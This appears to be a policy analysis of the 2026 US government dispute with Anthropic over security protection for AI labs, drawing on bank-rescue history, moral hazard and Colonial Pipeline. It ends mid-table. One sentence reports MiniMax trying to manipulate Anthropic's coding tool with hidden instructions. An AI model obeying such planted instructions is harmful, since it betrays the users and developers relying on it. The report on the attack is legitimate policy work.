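On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its new Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

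Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave his reasons in the letter, which Reuters saw. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models. In effect, the government was imposing a crude form of protection on the company, since the order shut out every foreigner, while staff vetting is meant to keep only a few risky people away from a model.

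Anthropic pulled back the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the government lost access along with everyone else. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts were told they would lose the model, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official quoted by *The Economist*'s defence editor said the agency's red teams, which stage mock attacks on their own side's networks, had also lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. That programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

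The loss probably mattered. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a test of internal networks. Even by the official's account, the NSA had been using the model to find holes in American defences. In the same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months.

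The restrictions lasted 18 days. Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), after his department reassessed the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had worked with the government in the meantime. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked." The order probably served partly as pressure, but its stated purpose was to keep the models away from rival states.

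The NSA's loss is weak evidence that the administration would sacrifice its own security to punish Anthropic. The loss followed from an order about foreign users and from the company's decision to pull back the release, and officials may not have foreseen it. Hegseth's March order to remove Claude from the department's systems is better evidence, because he gave up the use of the model on purpose.

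### A divided government

In August the California court struck down one of the two designations. On 2 September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company was back on the right side. A day later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied on social media that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry. Curi (2026) observed in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned.

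On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for its view that relying on Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for supporting AI regulation. They found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. In their view, balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the secretary of war (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

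Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

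If the ruling stands, other labs will have more reason to believe a threat to cut them out of military business. Employees of OpenAI and Google were following the case closely enough to file a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic. But the ruling does not make a threat to withhold protection more credible, because the 2018 law covers only purchasing.

The split between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department matters more for protection, because security help comes from several agencies that answer to different people. The NSA is part of the Department of War, the FBI belongs to the Justice Department, and CISA to the Department of Homeland Security. If Hegseth told the NSA to stop helping a lab, the FBI could still investigate foreign agents there, and CISA could still help after a breach. A lab that expected at least one agency to keep helping would fear the threat less,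 although the FBI could not replace everything the NSA knows about foreign hackers. The president would have to commit all of the agencies to refusing help to make the threat convincing.

### What is known about protection

The California court's list of penalties covers purchases, use and the business of contractors, but not threat warnings, counterintelligence or help after a break-in. It therefore doesn't show whether the FBI kept briefing Anthropic about foreign agents, or whether the NSA would have helped if hackers had got into the company's servers. The available evidence on both questions is indirect, and most of it concerns AI companies in general.

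On 23 April, seven weeks after the designation, the White House promised in a memorandum on distillation to share information with "U.S. AI companies" about foreign campaigns, including the tactics and the groups behind them. The passage, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, contains no exception for a company in dispute with the government. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Chinese companies had been distilling models from Anthropic and other labs, so Anthropic stood to benefit from any deterrent effect.

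The warnings may be hard for a lab to replace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can exchange information through an industry group, but Just Security notes that they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. An agency that hears from all of them can spot a campaign spread across several companies, which a single lab would see only in part.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in early June, comes closer to the help that a government could reserve for some labs. He gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence, the energy secretary and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure leading American AI. The partnerships could include most of what a lab would want from the state: threat intelligence, joint mock attacks, help with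 vetting staff, security research, and better protection for data centres.

The word "willing" allows officials to include or exclude Anthropic. The natural reading is that a company qualifies if it wants the help, and nothing in the passage requires it to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. But Hegseth was one of the officials in charge of setting up the partnerships, and an official who wanted to exclude Anthropic could do so without announcing it. The memorandum does not specify whether a company designated as a supply chain risk is eligible.

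In the memorandum, Trump also told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy, under which no vendor may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security, such as for "threat intelligence sharing." The drafters evidently expected that an agency might want to keep exchanging intelligence with a company it was otherwise dropping, but they did not say who would share with whom. AI companies learn a lot about hackers by monitoring their own customers, so the exception may have been meant mainly to keep that information coming to the government.

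On 8 September, five days after Michael repeated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies that were distilling American models. This was the clearest public act of protection. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

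The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude and other models since late 2024, and Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT. They said Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5, MiniMax had tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool with hidden instructions, and Z.AI had taken material from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. They also said the companies disguised their traffic with fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that strip out customer information. When a lab blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another.

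The NSA, FBI and CISA warned that distillation helps China's military and its hackers, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They advised labs to improve detection, share intelligence and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so it was advising on how to stop China from copying Claude while another part of the department was excluding Claude as a security risk.

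The advisory shows that the agencies were still tracking attacks on Claude and were willing to publish defences that Anthropic could use. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would refuse a request for help, because a public advisory goes to every lab at once and the most useful help against theft of the weights is secret. The agencies would have written an advisory to protect OpenAI and Google anyway. They could have left Claude out, but Anthropic could still have read the advice, and the other labs would have had a less complete picture of how the campaigns worked.

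The government's response to an actual breach would be better evidence. In April unauthorised users got access to Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents. They were able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights. If the FBI or the NSA helped Anthropic identify them, the government would have helped a lab under sanction. If Anthropic asked for help and the agencies refused, that would be a strong counterexample.

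VandeHei's December report on encryption research shows that Anthropic and the security agencies were still talking late in the year. In that case the lab was giving information to the government, but officials who feared that China would steal the work had a reason to help protect it, whatever the Pentagon thought of the company's contract terms.

### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, the government punished the company but kept protecting its models. Anthropic lost money and customers because of the penalties, but none of the known ones made its weights easier to steal. The June order was meant to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, and the September advisory helped defend them against copying. This is what we would expect if the argument about empty threats is right. A government with several ways to hurt a lab will prefer those that don't also help China, so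 its willingness to withhold protection is never tested.

On the other reading, the dispute shows that the government will hurt itself to punish a lab. Hegseth gave up an AI model that his forces were using in military operations, and the Pentagon kept the designation even after the Commerce Department had reconciled with the company. Officials who are angry or want to make an example of one contractor may not weigh costs as carefully as the model assumes. They might withhold threat briefings too, especially if they thought a theft was unlikely or that a later administration would bear the consequences.

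By dropping Claude, the government showed that it valued firmness more than keeping Claude. But it had other suppliers and up to six months to make the transition, and the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, so its loss was probably far below the $20 billion that withholding protection costs in the worked example. Dropping Claude is therefore weak evidence that the government would accept a loss that large to stay firm.

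The first reading therefore fits the evidence slightly better. The protective measures on record were either public or compulsory, so they don't show what an agency would do if Anthropic asked for secret help. The dispute was also a poor test of the threat. Hegseth's demand concerned what the military could do with Claude, and his main penalty was to stop using it, which follows fairly naturally from a disagreement over use. Leaving the company open to Chinese spies would not have addressed his worry that Claude might fail in combat. In a dispute over a safety agreement, officials might find it easier to justify refusing security help, because the lab would have rejected security or safety conditions.

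The dispute may have made a threat to withhold protection more useful, even if the government would never have carried it out, because such a threat can work without the lab being certain that the government means it. Before 2026, an American lab could reasonably have assumed that its own government would not treat it like a foreign adversary. After the designation, executives at other labs have less reason to be sure how far an angry official would go. The effect may be modest, since they also saw the NSA using Mythos within weeks and the Commerce Department lifting its restrictions within a month.

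Congress may make it easier to see which companies the agencies help. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would require the executive branch to assess attempts to extract American models and the assistance it gives the models' owners. The executive branch would have to report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. If the reports broke the assistance down by company, legislators could check whether a lab in Anthropic's position was getting less than its competitors.

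## Bank rescues and the origin of "too big to fail"

Bank regulators have faced the same choice that a government would face over an AI lab that refused to cooperate. They say they will not rescue badly run banks, but when a large one gets into trouble, they have to decide whether to let it collapse even though that would hurt everyone else. They have made this choice many times and mostly in public, so economists have been able to measure how far banks and investors believe they will refuse a rescue.

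A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits for years at a time, but many customers can ask for their money back at any moment. If enough of them do so at once, even a sound bank runs out of cash. Governments insure deposits to prevent these runs, usually up to a limit, so large depositors still have a reason to avoid reckless banks. A bank is too big to fail if people expect the government to cover deposits above the limit, or rescue the bank itself, because its collapse would harm others.

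### Continental Illinois

In 1983 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, began trying to make large depositors more careful. When some banks failed, it repaid deposits in full up to the $100,000 limit but only part of any amount above that, based on what it expected to recover from the bank's assets. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter in its history of the banking crises of the 1980s, reports that the agency did this 13 times in 1983 and 1984. The agency hoped to extend the method to banks of every size.

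In May 1984 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank. Continental had nearly tripled its commercial lending in five years and had bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly to oil and gas explorers. When Penn Square failed in 1982, the FDIC repaid only the insured deposits. Within days of the first rumours about Continental, the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and a $4.5 billion loan package from 16 other banks did not stop the withdrawals. Regulators then arranged $2 billion in new capital, and the FDIC promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, regardless of the insurance limit. This promise effectively ended the FDIC's experiment with leaving uninsured depositors to bear losses.

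Regulators feared that Continental's failure would spread. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental, and the FDIC calculated that 66 of them had more invested there than their entire capital. Congressional staff objected that this overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and whatever the banks would later recover. Researchers have since found mixed but generally weak evidence in share prices that investors expected other banks to fail, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. The regulators may well have overestimated the damage, but they acted on what they believed in May 1984. The credibility of a threat to abandon an AI lab likewise depends on how much damage officials think a theft would do, and their estimate may be far off.

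The 13 earlier cases did not make it easier to refuse to rescue a bank of Continental's size. Similarly, a government that withheld security help from several minor AI labs would probably build little reputation for being willing to leave a leading one unprotected.

Continental's directors seem to have understood their leverage over regulators. In 1982, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker advised them to change the bank's management and lending policy. By the FDIC chairman's later account, they replied that this would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would be to blame. The regulators did not require the changes. A leading lab could make a similar argument against almost any penalty by warning that the penalty would make it fall behind China.

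In 1984 C. T. Conover, the official who supervised national banks, admitted to Congress that regulators had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail", and the phrase came into common use.

In 1991 Congress tried to constrain regulators with a law that required the FDIC to handle each bank failure in the way that cost its insurance fund least, which often meant letting uninsured depositors lose money. These depositors went unprotected in 19% of failures between 1986 and 1991, and in 62% between 1992 and 1994. But the law made an exception for failures that threatened the whole financial system. To use it, regulators need two-thirds majorities on the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the agreement of the treasury secretary, who must consult the president. The law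 therefore made refusal normal for ordinary banks but still allowed rescues of the largest, none of which failed in the years just after it passed.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The most famous refusal came in September 2008. The Federal Reserve had drawn much criticism for rescuing the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, and by autumn a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, was running out of cash. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the big Wall Street firms, "There will be no bailout for Lehman", according to CNNMoney (2008). Private rescue deals fell through, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on 15 September.

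On Tuesday the government rescued the insurer AIG with an initial $85 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Congressional Oversight Panel's 20/20 Hindsight On AIG*, 2010). The total eventually reached $182 billion (Carrier Management, 2014). Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that AIG's failure would have been "catastrophic" and would have intensified the run on banks around the world (Fortune, *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman*, 2010).

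Accounts differ on why officials refused one firm and saved the other. Bernanke and his colleagues have said that they wanted to save Lehman but had no legal power to do so, because the firm lacked the collateral for a large enough loan. Ball (2016) disagrees in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, after examining the firm's accounts and the official investigations. He estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months and had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending programme would have accepted. He found no sign that officials had examined the collateral before they decided. He thinks the evidence points to political pressure against another bailout and to officials who did not fully foresee the damage. He also concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave that authority to the Federal Reserve.

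Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) was less sure of a single cause and listed financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons for not rescuing Lehman. Eric Rosengren, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, told colleagues that they had no choice because the Treasury did not want to put money in, but that they had taken "a calculated bet". Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, saying that Lehman's troubles were well known and that investors had had time to prepare. His explanation also suggests that officials expected limited harm.

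The FCIC judged the weeks that followed to be the worst market disruption in postwar American history, as investors realised that some large firms might not get help. The commission also found that the government's inconsistency in rescuing some firms and not others had increased uncertainty, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported.

Governments do sometimes refuse a rescue, even when refusing turns out to be very costly. But refusing to rescue Lehman brought little of the lasting credibility that could have justified it. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a study of 781 banks in 90 countries, found that Lehman's default made banks more careful in the short run but not in the long run. Governments had meanwhile spent enormous sums rescuing Lehman's competitors. In the worked example, the state gains $5 billion in reputation by carrying out its threat, and it would lose much of that if it then helped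 the next lab.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

In March 2023 regulators applied the exception in the 1991 law to Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest American bank. Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) compares it with Continental because both banks relied on a concentrated group of depositors, many of whom had more in the bank than the insurance covered. At Silicon Valley Bank more than 90% of deposits were above the limit, by then $250,000. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Three days later, regulators promised to repay every depositor in full. They let the shareholders lose their money and removed the senior managers.

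Few people would have called this bank too big to fail before the weekend it became so, when officials feared that uninsured depositors elsewhere would run too. An AI lab's importance could change just as fast, for example if it made a breakthrough in an unreleased model. A threat that was credible when the government made it might therefore no longer be credible when the time came to carry it out.

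Credit Suisse failed in the same month, and its case is stronger evidence against the reforms made after 2008, when governments required the largest banks to prepare plans for their own failure. The Swiss authorities had a plan to turn Credit Suisse bondholders' claims into new capital while the bank stayed open. They set it aside because they feared that carrying it out would spread the panic abroad. Instead, they arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS for about 3 billion francs, supported by central bank loans and a state guarantee. They also wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, yet the shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received the 3 billion.

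*Twelve years after the financial crisis*, a critical response to an international review of the reforms, had warned of some of these difficulties two years earlier. It argued that important gaps remained in the handling of banks with major operations in several countries, in the funding available during a failure, and in the politics. A plan to withhold help from an AI lab would face at least the political problem.

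### What investors thought a rescue was worth

A lab's belief that the state will protect it is hard to observe, but investors' beliefs about banks show up in share prices. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, studied the days around Conover's testimony. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given how the whole market moved. Shares in the banks that seemed protected gained, while shares in the other banks lost. The effect varied with a bank's size and solvency.

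Conover had not listed the protected banks, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the government would not let any of the 11 largest fail. O'Hara and Shaw found that investors reacted to the newspaper's account rather than to the policy he had intended. So a government can create an expectation of rescue without promising anything. AI labs might likewise come to expect help after reading a memorandum about protecting American AI, even if the officials who wrote it meant to keep their options open.

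After the Continental rescue, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York proposed a policy of "constructive ambiguity", under which no bank could be certain of rescue. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC at the time, later wrote that his colleagues agreed to it but investors still knew the largest banks were safe. Ambiguity works better for mid-sized banks, because investors are already unsure whether the government would rescue those banks.

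The reforms after 2008 provide a larger test. Governments required big banks to fund themselves with more capital, supervised them more closely and acquired powers to wind them down. In its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, examined whether investors now believed that governments would let such banks fail. If they did, large banks should no longer raise money much more cheaply than comparable firms without protection.

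One of the estimates came from a method that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York developed. It compares returns on shares in the most important banks with those in other large banks, after allowing for other risks. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020) reports that investors accepted annual returns 1.57 percentage points lower from the most important banks before the crisis, 2.37 points lower between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 points lower afterwards. The banks' advantage had therefore fallen by a full point from its peak, but it was only slightly smaller than before the crisis.

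Other methods, based on bond prices and on the cost of insuring against a bank's default, gave varied results. Overall, the Financial Stability Board found that the advantage had fallen since the reforms but was still at least as high as before the crisis. It cautioned that prices before 2008 are a poor baseline because they did not fully reflect risk, and that other things had changed besides the reforms. The advantage tended to be smaller in countries that had carried out more of the reforms. It was larger where governments had less debt, presumably because investors thought those governments could better afford a rescue. Ten years of laws, plans and capital rules had made refusal somewhat more believable. The Credit Suisse takeover came two years after the evaluation.

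### Whether protected banks take more risks

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A bank that expects to be rescued can lend more recklessly, because its owners keep the gains if the loans go well. Its depositors and creditors also have less reason to watch it or to charge it more for taking risks.

This is difficult to prove, because a rescued bank was in trouble by definition, through either bad luck or bad behaviour. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) looked for factors, such as regional politics, that changed a German bank's chance of rescue but not its riskiness. An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), reports that rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states where banks had been rescued before.

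They estimated each bank's chance of rescue from these and other factors, then tested whether banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often. The data covered 1995 to 2006 and, in the earlier version, 3,517 banks. Moving from a low expectation of rescue to a high one (two standard deviations) raised the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4% in the published results, and from 6.2% to 9.9% in the earlier version. Both are large effects, though most of the banks were small cooperatives and the rescue money came from the industry's own insurance funds.

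Dam and Koetter also found that warnings from supervisors did not reduce the effect of expected rescue on risk-taking. Fines reduced it on almost every measure of risk, while action against managers, such as restricting their responsibilities, reduced it only on their main measure. A supervisor may therefore be able to rescue banks without making them reckless, if the people in charge expect to be penalized.

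Other evidence is less clear. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* studied German savings banks that lost their state guarantees after the European Commission ruled against them. Investors demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds soon after the announcement, while a control group saw no change, and the paper concludes that guarantees may cause substantial moral hazard. But Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, found no sign in a large sample from developed countries that guarantees made protected banks riskier, unless the state owned them. The protected banks' competitors took much more risk. A protected bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its competitors, which then have thinner profits and less to lose.

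If AI labs behaved the same way, helping a holdout could make the labs that had joined the agreement less careful. The holdout would get protection without the agreement's delays and costs, and the members might cut corners to keep up.

### What a lab would do if it expected help

A lab that expects state protection has less reason to pay for its own security. Suppose the lab in the worked example can spend $3 billion on extra security that would remove 60% of whatever risk of theft remains. As before, a theft costs the lab $20 billion and the state $100 billion.

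| | Chance of theft | Lab's expected cost, including its spending | State's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state help, no extra spending | 30% | $6.0bn | $30bn |
| No state help, lab spends $3bn | 12% | $5.4bn | $12bn |
| State help, no extra spending | 10% | $2.0bn | $10bn |
| State help, lab spends $3bn | 4% | $3.8bn | $4bn |

Without help, the lab buys the extra security. If it expects help, it doesn't, because the risk is already low enough that the spending would no longer pay for itself. The country would be better off if the lab spent the $3 billion anyway, since that would cut the state's expected loss by $6 billion.

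Moral hazard matters only if a theft would cost the lab between about $17 billion and $50 billion. If the lab would lose more than that, it would buy the extra security even if it expected state help, and if it would lose less, it would not buy the security even without that expectation.

Moral hazard may also be weaker in AI than in banking. A bank's creditors get their money back after a rescue, but security help makes theft less likely without compensating a lab for a stolen model. Some kinds of help also make the lab's own security spending more useful, since a classified warning is of little use to a company without the staff to act on it.

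*Bailouts and systemic insurance* describes another effect that works in the lab's favour. A bank has more reason to monitor its loans if rescues protect it from other banks' failures. Similarly, when several labs have interchangeable models, each lab's precautions are worth more once the state protects the others.

Refusing to help would not remove the larger reason labs underspend, which is that each lab counts only its own loss. In the table, a lab that expects no help spends the $3 billion and still faces a 12% chance of theft, higher than if the state had helped and the lab had spent nothing. Governments that want labs to spend more would do better to require it, much as capital rules require a bank's owners to put more of their own money at risk.

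### Protecting the weights and charging the owner

Continental's rescuers removed its top managers and directors, and its shareholders lost nearly everything. The R Street Institute therefore calls the rescue a bailout of the creditors. The FDIC's own history describes the bank as "too big to liquidate" rather than "too big to fail", because the government kept it operating but did not protect its owners' investment.

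A government could deal with a holdout lab in a similar way. It would protect the model weights, because their theft would hurt everyone, but penalize the company for refusing to cooperate. It could charge for the help, fine the company or exclude it from public contracts. In the worked example, joining costs the lab $1 billion, so the lab would join if it expected to lose more than that by refusing. If the lab thought courts had an even chance of striking the penalty down, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

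A threat to fine the lab would also be more credible than a threat to refuse help, because leaving the lab exposed costs the state $20 billion in expected damage, while a fine brings money in. The fine would still have to be large enough to change the lab's decision. Anthropic's refusal in 2026, with possibly billions of dollars in contracts at stake, suggests that some labs would hold out against penalties well over $1 billion.

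Continental needed money within days, so it had to accept the regulators' terms. But a lab that feels safe can turn down help that comes with a bill or a change of management, which would leave its weights less secure. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the lab has joined the agreement, not on whether it accepts protection.

Separating an asset from its owner also takes preparation. In 1984 the FDIC wanted to put capital directly into Continental's bank, but existing debt contracts forced it to go through the parent company, so it also protected the parent's bondholders. By 1988 it was putting money directly into the banks it rescued. Later reforms set up this separation in advance. Large banking groups issue much of their loss-absorbing debt from a parent company, and regulators can impose losses on those creditors while keeping the group's banks open. Investors seem to believe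 regulators would do this, since the Financial Stability Board found that they regard the parents' debt as riskier than the banks' debt.

Plans for failure, known as living wills, serve the same purpose. Under a 2010 law, the largest American banks must show how regulators could wind them down quickly and in good order. If a plan is not credible, regulators can take action against the bank, including making it sell businesses, according to the Atlanta Fed. An AI lab's version might list every place where its weights are stored and who could lock down access to them or move them to a secure government site in an emergency. An agency could then act quickly without first having to persuade the lab's managers.

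But a lab is harder to separate from its owners than a loan book is. Much of its value lies in its researchers, who may leave if the government removes the managers they came to work for. Fines and lost contracts are less likely to drive them away, although a large enough fine would slow the lab's research and reduce its lead over foreign rivals.

### Where AI labs differ from banks

Bank regulators usually decide whether to step in during a visible crisis, and they can wait until the last weekend and still save the bank. Security help is useful mainly before a theft, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The government would therefore have to start protecting a lab that refuses to cooperate early, perhaps while still bargaining with it. The lab could use delay as leverage, because each month it negotiates without protection exposes the government to a loss as well.

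Refusing may also be easier when there is no visible crisis. Regulators who let a large bank fail expect to be blamed within days, as Continental's directors reminded them. Officials who withhold security help run less risk of blame, because even if a theft came to light years later, it would be hard to prove that a briefing or a mock attack would have prevented it. The model in the worked example uses the expected damage to the country, but officials may respond more to the damage they expect to be blamed for.

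Losses are easier to measure in banking, too. The FDIC could count Continental's exposed creditors, and it later put its own final loss at about $1.1 billion, or a little over 3% of the bank's assets. Market prices also give a running estimate of how likely investors think a rescue is. No market prices the theft of model weights, so a lab has no similar estimate to use.

The record of 2008 gives a very rough idea of the odds of refusal. Of the five troubled giants that the inquiry commission discussed together (Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Lehman and AIG), the government let only Lehman go bankrupt. That is 20%, slightly below the 25% chance of refusal at which the lab in the worked example would give in. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they were not independent, since officials rescued AIG the day after they watched Lehman fail. Nobody has yet seen what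 the theft of a leading AI model would do to a country. Officials could underestimate the damage, as Ball thinks they did with Lehman, and later regret refusing to protect a lab.

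## Colonial Pipeline: a firm that put off security reviews and was helped anyway

Banks in trouble mainly need money. The American fuel company Colonial Pipeline needed help with a cyberattack in May 2021, so its case is closer to that of an AI lab. Colonial had spent the previous year putting off security reviews that the government wanted to carry out, but the government still helped it within hours. However, nobody had threatened to refuse Colonial help, and the company had not turned down any agreement, so helping it did not put a reputation for firmness at risk.

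### The postponed reviews

Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, roughly 45% of what the East Coast uses. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, gave these figures at a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has overseen pipeline security since 2001. It had the power to impose rules but relied on voluntary guidelines for almost 20 years. Jack Fox, who ran its pipeline programme until 2016, thought this got better results because he could get a company to change something the next day with one phone call. He also had few people to enforce rules, and a 2014 reorganisation left him as the programme's only employee, according to Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight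 of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021).

In December 2018 TSA and CISA, the government's civilian cyber agency, began offering pipeline companies a detailed review of their computer networks. Specialists study how the networks fit together, analyse some of the traffic on them and list the weaknesses they find. The review is free, and a company can decline it or ignore the advice.

TSA first asked Colonial to take part in a security review in 2020. Colonial replied that it was under a COVID lockdown and moving to a new headquarters. The two sides talked again in March 2021 and tentatively agreed on mid-May. Colonial had wanted about six weeks to finish some updates to its systems, according to later testimony by Sonya Proctor, the TSA official in charge, and that period ended a week after the attack.

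At a hearing published as *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2021), subcommittee chair Bonnie Watson Coleman said TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times to accept physical or cyber reviews, and that Colonial had not answered some of its emails. A week earlier, she had told Blount that delaying for so long "amounts to declining", according to CyberScoop's *Congress pummels Colonial Pipeline CEO over government coordination after disruptive ransomware incident*. Blount said he was shocked to hear that his company had refused. Proctor agreed with him that Colonial had only rescheduled, and said other companies had also asked for delays during the pandemic.

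Colonial's reasons explain part of the delay. But TSA had found a way to conduct the reviews remotely and completed 23 of them in the first five months of 2021. Watson Coleman said that Colonial had turned down a remote review as well. The company probably meant to take part eventually, but with no deadline and no penalty, it could keep putting the review off. An AI lab could stall in the same way, by continuing to negotiate over a safety agreement without rejecting it. A government that threatened to withhold help from labs that refuse to cooperate would therefore have to set a date after which delay counted as refusal.

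It is unclear whether a review would have stopped the attack. Blount doubted it, and described the review as a kind of questionnaire. Proctor said in written testimony that it goes further than that. Colonial's own tests, in which hired experts tried to break in, had missed the weakness the hackers used.

### The attack and the ransom

On 29 April an intruder logged in to Colonial's network with an employee's username and password, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The account was for an old remote-access system that the company no longer meant to use, and it required only a password. Multifactor authentication, which also requires something like a code from the user's phone, might have kept the intruder out. RAND puts that precaution in SL1, the lowest of its five security levels for AI labs.

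Colonial's staff found a ransom note on 7 May. DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted the company's business computers. Colonial could not be sure that the hackers hadn't also reached the separate systems that run the pipeline, so it shut the whole line for most of a week. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to Senator Josh Hawley. By June, investigators had found no sign that the hackers had reached the pipeline systems.

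The next day the company paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, for the decryption key. The government advises victims not to pay, because ransoms encourage more attacks, but it leaves the choice to them. Colonial did not ask the government before paying. Blount said he had put the country's interests first. The key worked imperfectly, and a month later the company was still restoring some of its finance systems.

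The ransom was small for Colonial. The company had paid its owners $670 million in dividends in 2018, more than its net income that year, and had spent just over $200 million on all its IT in the past five years. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial had considered what a cyberattack could do to consumers or the US economy when it decided how much to spend. He said it had not approached the matter that way, although running the pipeline safely had always been its main goal. Like Colonial, AI labs have a reason to spend too little on security, because an attack would also harm people outside the company.

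Moral hazard may also have played a part, but probably not because of the government. Colonial had cyber insurance, and Blount expected the insurers to cover the ransom. Nothing in his testimony suggests that the company neglected its defences because it expected a federal rescue.

### Who received the help

The government's main aim was to get fuel to the public. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort to Address Colonial Pipeline* (2021) said the administration was trying to avoid disruption to communities, the armed forces and others who relied on the pipeline. According to Bloomberg's *White House Faces Rising Pressure as Gasoline Shortages Grow*, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended limits on how easily gasoline may evaporate in 12 states and Washington, D.C., so that suppliers could bring in fuel from elsewhere. S&P Global's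 *US 'stands ready' for shippers' Jones Act waiver requests* (2021) reported that the Department of Transportation allowed overweight fuel trucks. The government also exempted one company from the Jones Act, which requires American ships for cargo between American ports.

| Help | Who gained most | Could the government have withheld it from Colonial alone? |
|---|---|---|
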